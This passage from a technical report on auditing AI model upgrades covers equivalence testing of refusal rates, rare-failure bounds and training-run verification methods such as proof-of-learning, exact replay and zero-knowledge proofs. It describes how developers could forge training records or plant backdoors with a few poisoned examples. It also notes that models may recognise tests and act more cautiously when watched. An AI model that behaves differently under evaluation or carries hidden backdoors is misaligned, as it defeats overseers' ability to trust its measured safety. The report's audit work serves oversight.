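Checking each type of harm separately takes many more trials. Applying a 1-point margin to all 44 kinds of risk in SORRY-Bench, for instance, could take around 360,000 trials per model. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) describes a rule under which a new model replaces the old one only if it is no worse on any part of the data. In one of the paper's small experiments, no candidate met this standard, so the old model stayed in place every time. A strict rule applied to too little data will often keep the old model even if the new one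 is no worse.

The formula also assumes that the auditor fixes the number of trials in advance. If the auditor checks the results after every hundred prompts and stops as soon as the models pass, the risk of a false pass rises above 5%. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) avoids this problem by widening the confidence interval enough to allow for repeated checks, so the auditor can stop at any point.

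### Failures too rare to observe

For the most serious kinds of harm, an acceptable model might fail so rarely that the auditor never sees it happen. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n.

When testing finds no failures, an auditor can use the rule of three to estimate how high the failure rate could still be. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and researchers use it to put an upper bound on the risk of side effects that did not appear in a drug trial. After 100 tests with no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests with no failures. If one test fails, the auditor needs about 47,000 in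 total.

If two models each pass 30,000 trials, both failure rates are probably below 1 in 10,000, but one could still be many times higher than the other. Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 1,000 harmful answers to ten million harmful requests.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a count of zero means little without knowing how thoroughly the researchers looked. Likewise, a count of zero harmful answers from a model means little without knowing how many the judge that labels them misses. If the judge recognises only half of the harmful answers and finds none in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is about 6/n instead of 3/n, so the auditor needs twice as many trials to reach the same bound.

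An auditor can apply the rule of three to training runs as well as prompts. If 59 runs produce no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that a new run would fail less than 5% of the time. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, fine-tuned nine language models to detect false answers, using four amounts of training data and 59 runs for each combination of model and data amount. When one of the models was trained on 2,000 examples, about one run in five fell below the required score, and several did little better than guessing.

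Testing a retrained model thoroughly therefore shows how that model behaves, but provides almost no evidence about how the next one will behave. Choi and colleagues also examined documentation for 300 popular fine-tuned models and found that none of it reported how often training failed. Fifty-nine runs are affordable for a small classifier but not for a frontier model, so an auditor has to test each retrained frontier model directly.

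### Why one answer per prompt is not enough

Two models can have equivalent average failure rates while failing on different prompts, so the auditor also needs to compare them prompt by prompt. This requires more than one answer per prompt from each model, because a model may refuse a request once and comply with it another time. If a model complies with a certain request 30% of the time, two answers from the same checkpoint will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7).

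In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often a model's response to the same harmful request changes with the sampling settings. He sent 876 harmful requests to four models with between 7 and 12 billion weights. Each model received each request 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures and five sampling seeds. A sampling seed fixes the random choice of words in an answer and is unrelated to the seed used in training. A language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 responses.

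The table shows how often the label changed when only the sampling seed varied.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Labels changed even at temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference. Rounding probably caused some of these changes, since Qwen 2.5 gave identical text on all five attempts for only 17.6% of requests. The judge caused others, giving different labels to identical responses for nine of the 154 requests where Qwen 2.5's text was the same all five times.

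Many label changes involve ambiguous cases. When Larsen merged partial help with refusal, the average share of requests whose labels changed fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. In his detailed study of Llama, the model's responses to requests for copyrighted text were by far the least consistent, while its responses to requests about self-harm were very consistent. The results may not apply to larger models.

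For the same Llama model, Larsen tested how often a smaller sample gave the same majority label as all five responses. At temperature 0, a single response matched 98.7% of the time. At temperature 1, a single response matched 90.3% of the time, and three responses matched 94.8% of the time. He recommends at least three responses per prompt, and ten or more for deployment decisions.

Labelling each prompt by the model's most common response can hide occasional compliance, which matters most for safety. If a model refuses a request four times out of five, the label is "refusal", but anyone who can ask again will soon get the harmful answer. An auditor should therefore estimate how often the model complies with each prompt, which requires more responses. After 20 refusals in 20 responses, the true compliance rate could still be as high as 14%. With 100 responses, the standard error of the estimated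 rate is at most 5 percentage points.

The best way to divide a fixed number of trials between prompts and repeated responses depends on what the auditor wants to compare. For average failure rates, one response to each of 8,100 prompts is better than 20 responses to each of 405, because a model's responses to the same prompt tend to agree. If they always agreed, 20 responses to a prompt would carry no more information than one. Comparing the models on individual prompts requires more responses to each prompt, and so fewer prompts. An auditor might run both tests, then summarise the prompt-by-prompt results with the correlation that Chang and colleagues used for retrained models.

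The auditor should also test the original checkpoint against itself, to see how much its replies vary when the model hasn't changed. In conversations with open-ended answers, Usama and Qadir found that regrouping the requests sent to an unchanged model altered the substance of 11% to 21% of its replies. A retrained model that differs from the original in 15% of its replies might therefore differ no more than the original does from itself.

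The scoring method has to stay the same too. When Singh changed only the rule for finding the final answer in a model's text, the model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. If a developer upgrades its judge between testing the old model and the new one, the auditor should rescore both sets of responses with the same judge.

### Comparing whole distributions of answers

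Refusal labels leave out most of what a model writes, so an auditor can also compare the full range of answers that two models give, without deciding in advance which differences matter. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for this that needs only samples of text.

Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), depends on a function k that measures how similar two answers are. For models P and Q, it is

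MMD = (average k for two answers from P) + (average k for two answers from Q) − 2 × (average k for one answer from each).

If the models behave identically, answers from different models are as similar as answers from the same model, and the MMD is zero. Suppose P starts its replies with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Dear" 10% of the time, while Q starts with "Sorry" 75% of the time and "Dear" 25% of the time. Let k be 1 if two replies start with the same word and 0 otherwise. Two replies from P match 82% of the time, two from Q match 62.5% of the time, and one from each match 70% of the time, so the MMD is 0.82 + 0.625 − 1.40 = 0.045.

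Long answers almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two answers have the same token. To find out whether an MMD is larger than chance would produce, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two models many times, recalculating the MMD after each shuffle. An original MMD larger than 95% of the shuffled values is evidence that the models differ.

The researchers tried the test on 25 prompts that asked for a continuation of a Wikipedia article, with an average of ten answers per prompt from each model. They checked whether it could detect quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits, and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The median detection rate across these changes was 77.4%, though the test was much less sensitive to a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It always detected the replacement of one model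 with another, except within the Llama family, where it succeeded about 75% of the time.

The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. It did so even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were from Wikipedia, which suggests that fine-tuning on one subject changes a model's answers on others. Auditors can use the same method to monitor commercial services. Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 services offering Llama models gave answers that differed detectably from those produced by the published weights.

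This kind of test is better suited to checking whether two models are identical than whether retraining has reproduced a model's safety behaviour. A retrained model that is not bit-identical will give at least slightly different answers, so with enough samples the test should detect a difference, but that difference may have nothing to do with safety. If the test does not detect one, the sample may have been too small, as with the Mythos checkpoints.

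An auditor can adapt the statistic by changing k. If k is 1 when both answers are refusals and 0 otherwise, the MMD becomes the average squared difference between the two models' refusal rates on each prompt. If two models each fail on five of 100 prompts, with no failures in common, their average refusal rates are equal. But their rates differ by 100 percentage points on ten prompts, so the MMD is 0.1. The auditor could then choose a margin for the MMD and test for equivalence, as with an average.

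An auditor with access to word probabilities can learn more from each answer. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that, for each prompt, takes one answer from the unknown model and about 100 from a trusted copy of the reference model. The auditor then checks whether the reference model is as likely to produce the unknown model's words as its own.

Probabilities may also give early warning of changes in behaviour. Usama and Qadir compared 256 updated models with their originals, mostly on multiple-choice questions. The share of answers that changed outside an update's intended area correlated at 0.94 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities on the same questions. Accuracy was a much poorer guide. In the medical and legal updates, average accuracy outside the intended area moved by at most 1.3 points, while 7% to 13% of the answers there switched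 between right and wrong.

### Comparing the models' internals

An auditor who has both models' weights can look for differences inside the models, an approach called model diffing. The basic method is to send both models the same prompts and compare their activations, the numbers they compute while processing each prompt. If the models share a pretrained checkpoint, the same position in the two lists of activations usually has a similar role, so the auditor can subtract one list from the other. The prompts with the largest differences suggest where post-training has had the most effect.

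Separately pretrained models are harder to compare because they may store the same information in different places. Chang and colleagues had to rotate the refusal pattern from one pretraining run before it would work in another. A crosscoder, a more elaborate tool, is a small network trained to describe both models' activations with one shared list of features. A feature that is active in only one model may represent something the other has not learned, although the crosscoder's own training can make features falsely appear exclusive to one model.

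Model diffing is most useful for deciding what to test. If a feature related to bank fraud appears only in the new model, the auditor can write prompts about bank fraud and measure whether the refusal rate has changed. A difference in activations does not by itself show that behaviour has changed. Behaviour may also change when average similarity is high, since one small feature could control how a model responds to a rare request. Usama and Qadir classify such methods as after-the-fact descriptions of differences, as opposed to tests against a limit the developer declared before training.

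### What a finite test cannot show

No auditor can test every prompt. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so there are more than 10²⁵⁵ possible texts of 50 tokens. Statistical tests instead treat the prompts as a random sample from a larger population, such as the requests a service receives in a month, and their conclusions apply to the average over that population. A model could fail every time a certain rare phrase appears and still have an overall failure rate below 1 in 10,000. An attacker who discovered the phrase could use it in every request.

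A dishonest developer could also prepare for a test it knows about. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) studied cryptographic methods that let a developer prove a model's score without revealing its weights. They showed that a model could be correctly certified as more than 99% accurate on the audit data and then score below 30% on new examples of the same kind. The certified score was therefore not a reliable guide to how the model would perform in use.

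The most direct safeguard is to test with prompts the developer has not seen. The developer first publishes a hash of the finished model, which prevents later changes, and the auditor then draws a new set of prompts. A handful of prompts would be enough to expose a gap as large as the one Luck and colleagues created. A model with 30% accuracy would answer all ten of ten new questions correctly only about six times in a million. Detecting a small or rare difference would still require the larger samples calculated above.

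A secret test set is hard to reuse because the developer may see the prompts when the auditor sends them to the model. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) lists rotated holdouts, sets of test questions that the auditor replaces over time, among the ways to make repeated testing cheaper. New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the auditor should give each new set to both models instead of comparing the new model's score with an old result. This requires someone to have kept the original checkpoint.

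Luck and colleagues also propose changing what a certificate has to guarantee. Under their definitions, a certification method is secure only if the model's measured performance extends to new data from the same source. They prove that their general design for such a method meets this requirement. The guarantee does not cover other kinds of data, so a model certified on ordinary harmful requests might still fail on disguised ones.

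Fresh prompts are less effective if a model can recognise that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves more cautiously during tests could pass an equivalence test with any number of new prompts if they still look like test prompts. This could happen without any deception by the developer.

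Auditors can make the test harder for a model to recognise by using real requests, with users' private details removed. Usama and Qadir propose running the new model alongside the old one on ordinary traffic and counting how often their decisions differ, which nobody has to label correct answers to do. But serious misuse is rare in ordinary traffic, and dangerous tasks that involve tools may be impossible to test safely outside a simulation.

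An auditor with access to the models' internals can also look for a pattern of activations that appears in tests but not in ordinary use, suppress it, and measure whether the model refuses less often. This check is only partly reliable, because the auditor may miss the relevant pattern, and suppressing it may disrupt other behaviour. When comparing two models, the auditor should run the check on both, since retraining could make a model better at recognising tests without changing its measured refusal rate.

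## How can an auditor check that a checkpoint came from the declared training run?

A model can pass every behavioural test and still contain a backdoor, a hidden harmful response to a phrase that no tester tried. An auditor may therefore want to check how the developer made the model. The developer declares the starting weights, data, code and seed, and claims that training with them produced a particular checkpoint. If the claim is false, the developer may have added undisclosed data or stopped training early to save money. Researchers can check such claims exactly for small models. In 2026, the company Gensyn published a record that lets outsiders rerun any pretraining step of a 1.6-billion-weight model. No developer appears to have published a comparable record for a frontier model.

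### Repeating the whole run

The simplest check is to train the model again from the declared starting point and compare the hashes of the two checkpoints. But the auditor would need as much computing power as the developer used, as well as the data and code, which most leading developers keep secret.

If retraining reproduced the checkpoint's weights, that would be close to conclusive evidence that the checkpoint came from the declared run. Different weights would show very little unless both parties had controlled the arithmetic during training. Comparing refusals instead of weights wouldn't help, since the refusals of Chang and colleagues' models differed almost as much after retraining on the same data as after training on other data.

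### Proof-of-learning and its tolerance

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed a cheaper check called proof-of-learning. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training and records which examples the model saw between them. The auditor picks a segment of the run, loads the checkpoint at its start, trains on the recorded examples and gets new weights θ̂. These will not quite equal the developer's next checkpoint θ, so the auditor accepts the segment if

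‖θ̂ − θ‖ ≤ ε,

where the left side is the distance between the two sets of weights and ε is a tolerance that allows for rounding differences. As Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, explain, the auditor reruns the segments where the weights changed most, on the assumption that honest training changes them only a little at a time.

The tolerance, ε, could let a dishonest developer cheat. The auditor restarts each segment from the developer's own checkpoint, so each check measures only the deviation within that segment. Over 1,000 segments, a developer could push the weights by almost ε in a chosen direction each time, shifting them by nearly 1,000ε in total while still passing every check. A developer might also skip the declared training and construct a series of checkpoints that are each close enough to what a rerun would give. A smaller ε would make forgery harder, but honest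 developers whose chips differ from the auditor's would also fail.

Srivastava and colleagues cite several teams that showed how to forge such records, including Fang and colleagues in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023). The records are also large. For GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, Srivastava and colleagues put the storage at 2.78 gigabytes per step if the developer saves the weights at every step.

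### Recording the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues removed the need for a tolerance by making the auditor's weights match the developer's exactly, even on a different type of GPU. Their method has three parts:

1. Both parties calculate with more digits than the finished model needs, such as 64 bits for a 32-bit model. Differences between chips then appear first in digits that the model will not keep.
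2. After each layer of the network, both parties round the result to 32 bits, which usually removes the difference.
3. When a result falls near the halfway point between two 32-bit numbers, the developer records whether it rounded up or down, and the auditor does the same.

As an example of the third part using whole numbers, suppose the developer's chip calculates 2.5000001, which rounds up to 3, while the auditor's chip calculates 2.4999999, which rounds down to 2. The developer records that it rounded up, and the auditor uses that record to round up too, so both get 3.

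Copying every rounding decision would cause new errors. If the developer's chip calculates 3.0000001, it rounds down to 3. The auditor's chip might calculate 2.9999999, which rounds up to 3, but copying "down" would turn it into 2. The developer therefore records "ignore" when a result is within a small distance, τ, of a number that 32 bits can store. Srivastava and colleagues chose τ separately for each kind of layer, because the differences between chips are larger for some kinds than for others.

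In tests, the method produced exactly matching weights for every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti. The table shows the costs.

| | ResNet-50 image classifier | GPT-2 language model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 23 million | 117 million |
| Training | 100 passes through 50,000 images | Fine-tuning on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare |
| Ordinary time per step | 24 seconds | 8 seconds |
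| Developer's time per step | 28 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Auditor's time per step | 31 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Smallest compressed log per step | 91 megabytes | 18 megabytes |

The main drawback was the size of the log. It recorded about 92 million decisions per step for GPT-2 and 456 million for ResNet-50, but the auditor needed only about 20 to 25 of them. Nobody could predict which ones, so the developer had to keep them all. Each GPT-2 step covered only 512 tokens, so at that rate the log for 400 billion tokens of training would take about 14,000 terabytes, even for a model this small.

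A dishonest developer could also exploit the close calls in rounding. If one step has 20 of them, the auditor would accept 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of rounding decisions, and the developer could search for one that leads to a model it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a limited threat, because the developer still has to use the declared data and cannot insert a backdoor of its choice. They also found that models trained on different GPUs ended only 1.1 units apart, compared with 133.2 for models that saw the data in a different order. But in Chang and colleagues' longer runs, rounding differences moved the weights almost as far as a new seed did. Finding a useful combination would still take a lot of compute, because the developer would have to continue training with each one to see what model it produced.

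The method deals with nondeterminism but not with the cost of a full rerun, because the auditor still repeats all of the training.

### Finding the first disputed step

If the auditor's final weights differ from the developer's, a judge has to decide who is right. The judge cannot repeat the whole run, so Srivastava and colleagues adapted a procedure from blockchain research that narrows the dispute to one short segment of training.

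It relies on a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. The developer hashes every checkpoint, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. For four checkpoints with hashes h₁ to h₄, the root is

H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄)),

where H is the hash function. Changing any checkpoint would change the root, so a developer who publishes this one short value commits to the entire sequence. The auditor builds a tree from the rerun and compares roots. If they match, the audit is over.

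If the roots differ, the two parties compare the hashes one level down. If the left hashes differ, the runs first diverged in the first half of training; otherwise, they diverged in the second half. The parties then repeat the comparison within that half. Each round halves the number of possible steps, so a run with a million checkpoints takes about 20 rounds (2²⁰ ≈ 1 million). At the end, the parties agree on one checkpoint and disagree on the next. The judge reruns the training between those two checkpoints to see whose result is correct. A developer who refuses to reveal a requested hash fails the audit.

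Arun and colleagues, most of whom work at Gensyn, developed a version of this procedure for larger models, which they call Verde. A customer hires at least two companies to do the same training, and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement. Hashing an eight-billion-weight model and its optimizer's records takes about 15 seconds, which is too slow to do after every step. The companies therefore save only N checkpoints at first. If their results differ, they rerun the one interval where the disagreement began, save N more checkpoints within it, and continue until they reach a single step. The extra training is

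1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

of the original run, or about 5% for N = 20 and 1% for N = 100. More checkpoints mean less retraining but more storage, up to a few terabytes for the eight-billion-weight model.

The referee can then narrow the dispute to a single operation within the training step, such as a matrix multiplication, using hashes that the companies send of each operation's inputs and outputs. Often the referee can settle the dispute without running the operation. If one company used a training example that was not in the agreed dataset, its hash will not match the commitment that both companies accepted at the start. The referee runs the operation only when the companies agree on the inputs but disagree on the output, and this takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

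Verde guarantees the right result if at least one company is honest. If all of them cheat, the referee will accept a wrong answer. Paying for every run at least twice may be reasonable for a small fine-tuning job but would be hard to justify for frontier pretraining.

### Getting the same result on every chip

Verde avoids rounding logs by requiring honest companies to get bit-identical results. Deterministic kernels fix the order of addition on one type of chip, and Gensyn's software library, RepOps, keeps the same order on every type.

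RepOps needs further rules to make different brands of chip agree. A chip can calculate a × b + c by rounding once at the end or after each operation, so RepOps makes every chip round twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes the other chips do so too. It also replaces each manufacturer's random-number generator with a formula that depends only on the seed and a number's position in the sequence.

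In 2025, RepOps worked on one GPU at a time. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete pretraining run on 48 GPUs that an outsider can check on a single machine. The model, Open-1B, has 1.61 billion weights and trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps over about a month. Gensyn published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a full checkpoint every 100 steps.

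To check a step, the auditor's computer performs the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn and adds up the gradients in the same order as the original cluster. The order of the data depends only on the seed and the dataset, so it stays the same when the number of GPUs changes. When the gradient became too large, the software followed a fixed rule and skipped five updates. This happened twice, and an auditor can reproduce both cases because nobody made the decision by hand. Engineering problems interrupted the run several times. Each time, Gensyn restarted from an earlier checkpoint and checked that the repeated steps gave the same hashes.

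Training took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as with ordinary software, depending on the number of machines. Hashing added about another six seconds to each step. To limit the slowdown, Gensyn did most of the calculations with 8-bit numbers, and the model's final loss differed by about 0.2 from that of an ordinary 16-bit version. A leading developer would be unlikely to accept these drawbacks.

Another approach makes the order of addition irrelevant. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, worked with a 4-bit format whose numbers have so few digits that a chip can often add them without rounding. They write each product in a sum as a whole-number multiple of a common unit. A chip's 32-bit adder can store every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. If the products are aₖbₖ and

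Σ|aₖbₖ| < 2²⁴,

then no partial sum can exceed the limit, whichever products the chip adds first. Every order therefore gives the same exact answer. This held for 99.2% of the matrix-multiplication results in a test on an eight-billion-weight model. CertiSum uses quick checks to identify results that are certain to be exact, and uses slower, exact calculations for the rest.

The table compares the largest demonstrations of these methods.

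| Method | Training | Chips | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded rounding, Srivastava and colleagues | Fine-tuning a 117-million-weight model | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 1.2 to 1.4 times for the developer |
| RepOps in 2025, Arun and colleagues | Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model on one GPU | NVIDIA GPUs | 2.3 times |
| RepOps in 2026, Donaghy and colleagues | Pretraining a 1.6-billion-weight model | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times |
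| CertiSum, Rhyner and colleagues | 200 steps with an 8-billion-weight model | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | 1.1 to 1.8 times |

The slowdowns have different baselines, so they are not directly comparable. CertiSum's figure is relative to ordinary 4-bit training, which is already fast. It suggests that exact training need not take several times as long, but it comes from only 200 steps, a very small part of a pretraining run.

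### Checking a random sample of steps

Exact replay lets an auditor check part of a run without setting a tolerance for numerical differences. One Open-1B step took 48 GPUs about 28 seconds, so replaying it on one such GPU takes roughly 22 minutes. Replaying all 80,957 steps on that GPU would take more than three years. Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the steps among many volunteers, which works only if enough people take part. An auditor working alone would have to check a sample of the steps.

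If a fraction f of the segments are false, the auditor needs about 3/f random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one, just as in testing for rare failures.

| False segments | Chance of detection with 300 checks | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 30,000 |

Sampling is therefore good at catching a developer who skipped much of the training, but much worse at catching one who inserted a backdoor, because a backdoor may affect very few steps. Donaghy and colleagues cite research by Souly and colleagues (2025) in which a few data points were enough to create one. If only one of Open-1B's 80,957 steps were false, an auditor would have to check about 76,900 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

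The developer has to publish the Merkle root before the auditor chooses the sample. Otherwise, the developer could prepare honest records for only the chosen segments. The auditor also has to confirm that each segment starts from the checkpoint where the previous one ended, and that the last one ends at the released model.

Saving checkpoints less often reduces storage but increases the computation needed for each check. Because Gensyn published full checkpoints only every 100 steps, an auditor who picks a random step may first have to replay about 50 others. Saving the weights after every step would avoid this, but *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) calculates that a model with 405 billion weights would need 81 terabytes of storage for every 100 steps.

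Even a small chance of detection may deter cheating. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers how rival countries could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. A country that wants to cheat secretly will be deterred if

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating.

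With a 3% chance of detection, the loss from getting caught would have to be more than about 33 times the gain to deter cheating. A government that would lose a treaty might face a loss that large, but a company facing a small fine could decide the risk was worth taking.

A failed check does not prove that anyone cheated. Cankaya notes that a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and that a cheater could blame such an accident. He recommends testing the system to learn how often harmless errors occur, and agreeing in advance on how to investigate a mismatch. With exact replay, an isolated hardware error would be easy to locate, because every repeat of the step would give the same result, which would differ from the recorded one. But a deliberate change to that step would produce the same kind of mismatch, so the auditor would still have to examine what the change did.

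### Testing for the declared data

Some checks look for traces of the training data instead of repeating the calculations. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes one based on how a model often fits its most recent training examples unusually well for a while. The developer shares checkpoints and declares which data it used between them, and the auditor tests whether each checkpoint has partly memorised the data that came just before it.

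Suppose that over one segment of training, the model's loss falls from 2.60 to 2.50 on the declared passages, but only from 2.60 to 2.58 on similar unseen passages. The extra drop of 0.08 suggests that the model trained on the declared passages. If the two losses had fallen equally, the auditor would suspect that the developer had trained on other data. Measuring loss takes much less compute than training the model and does not require an exact numerical match.

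This kind of test is better at finding missing data than extra data. An auditor who has the declared passages can check the model for signs of them, but cannot check for a secret passage without knowing what it says. A developer who trained on all the declared data and added a few poisoned examples would probably pass. According to Srivastava and colleagues, the test resists several attacks that defeat proof-of-learning, but the temporary memorisation may not always occur. They also say the test applies only to supervised learning, where the model learns from fixed examples, so it does not cover reinforcement learning.

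### Testing whether one model descends from another

An auditor may need to know only which pretrained checkpoint a model came from, for example when a developer claims that a new model is a fine-tuned version of one the auditor has already examined. Fine-tuning usually changes weights much less than pretraining does, so a fine-tuned model's weights are normally closer to those of the checkpoint it started from than to those of models from other runs.

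To judge whether a similarity is more than chance, the auditor can compare the new model with its claimed parent and with 99 unrelated models of the same design. If the claimed parent were also unrelated, it would have a 1% chance of being the most similar of the 100. The comparison models have to be realistic alternatives, preferably trained on similar data. Otherwise, the claimed parent might be the most similar only because it was trained on the same text as the new model.

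A dishonest developer could disguise a model's weights by reordering its internal units. An auditor can avoid this problem by comparing behaviour, which does not require access to the weights. Chang and colleagues, for example, matched models to pretraining runs by their jailbreak failures. Their results also suggest that such a test could distinguish a descendant from a rerun, because models that shared a pretraining run had much more similar failures than same-seed reruns did.

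A descent test can connect a model to an earlier checkpoint, but it does not show how the developer made that checkpoint or what happened afterwards. For example, a model that someone has fine-tuned to include a backdoor is still a descendant of the original.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

All methods that replay training require the auditor to see the weights and data. A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer keep them secret. The developer publishes hashes of the starting weights, data and final weights, then produces a proof that the declared training, run on those starting weights and data, gives those final weights. The auditor can check the proof quickly without learning anything else about the weights or data.

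Producing the proof is slow. Kaizen, a 2024 system, proved single training steps for a version of the VGG-11 image classifier with 10 million weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that Kaizen took 882 seconds (about 15 minutes) per step, while Srivastava and colleagues report 22 minutes. Training and auditing the same kind of step with recorded rounding decisions took six seconds.

Researchers have handled larger models by proving less of the training. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, ordinary fine-tuning changes about 16.8 million weights, whereas LoRA might train only 65,536. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that VeriLoRA proved one LoRA step for OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights, in about 250 seconds. They estimate that existing zero-knowledge systems can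 handle models up to about that size.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of about 17 to 31 seconds per step for similar fine-tuning, depending on the size of the added matrices. A run of 10,000 steps would therefore take at least 47 hours to prove, but a laptop can check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. *zkLLMPoT* claims to certify the outcome of training for a much larger model in less time than earlier systems needed for one step of a small one. The two times are for different tasks, since this certificate does not cover training step by step.

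Zero-knowledge proofs are still far from practical for full pretraining. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that they would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. On the same hardware, a one-month run would then take about 40,000 years. Existing systems also replace the GPU's floating-point arithmetic with arithmetic that does not round in the same way, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one in an ordinary training run. Tiny differences can grow during training, which could prevent an auditor from matching a particular checkpoint.

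Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to make such proofs practical by sampling. The developer would train with deterministic arithmetic and publish hashes of intermediate results at every step. A separate device would record hashes of the data passed between machines, making it harder to invent a record of training that never took place. When the auditor challenged a step, the developer would rerun it and prove that randomly chosen parts of the calculation matched the earlier hashes.

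They estimate that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype would take about three years. The team has not built the system and lists 13 unsolved problems. The first version would not cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which are both common in frontier systems. Cankaya also treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback for now, and would first have isolated computers recheck random samples inside the developer's facility.

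### From a verified record to a claim about safety

A fully verified record shows that the declared data and procedure produced a particular checkpoint. This rules out some problems, such as secret fine-tuning or a backdoor planted with undisclosed data. It also makes other claims easier to check. If a developer says it removed instructions for making biological weapons from its training data, the auditor can search the declared dataset knowing that the model was trained on that dataset.

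The declared data may itself be harmful. An audit gives certainty only about the data, although Donaghy and colleagues argue that it lets people be certain which biases may be present in a model. Open-1B's collection contains 332 million documents. Reading one every second without stopping would take more than ten years, and a backdoor might depend on only a few of them. Even if every document were harmless, nobody can tell from the training data what a model will refuse. Runs that follow the same recipe can fail on different prompts, so the auditor still has to test the checkpoint.

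The record also has to include every stage that shapes the model's behaviour. Open-1B's record covers pretraining, but developers mainly use post-training to teach models to refuse. Supervised fine-tuning should be much easier to verify, since it is short enough to replay in full. For reinforcement learning, the developer would have to save the model's own answers and the rewards they received.

An accurate record of one training run can mislead if the developer doesn't disclose other runs. Suppose a developer trains ten models with different seeds, tests them all on the same harmful requests and releases the one with the best score. That model's training record would be accurate, but its score would probably overstate its safety, because the developer would have picked it partly for chance success on those requests. Committing to a seed before training would help, as long as the developer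 couldn't secretly abandon a run and start another. An auditor can also test the released model on new requests, and use the verified record to check that they were not in its training data.

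## Do published safety evaluations describe the model being served?

Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a published safety evaluation describes the model that answers their requests. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall reported that most of the developers they examined publish safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to match a served model to those results. The tested and served systems often differ for ordinary reasons, such as an update, a new filter or a software fault. A hash of the weights would reveal an update that changed the weights, but not a new filter that runs outside the model.

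### What developers disclose

In their Silent Updates Scorecard, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions about public documents and ordinary API access. They also scored seven hosts, companies that run models for other developers, on four further questions.

| What an outsider can find | Companies |
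|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A documented identifier that stays fixed to one version | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the versions that general names currently point to | 2 of 9 |
| A change log that flags safety-related changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to match the served model to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |

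OpenAI had the highest total, 23 points out of 37, but its report on GPT-5 does not specify which dated version of the model produced the safety scores. The report gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers can request a dated version called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". None of the seven companies with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated version its chatbot was running.

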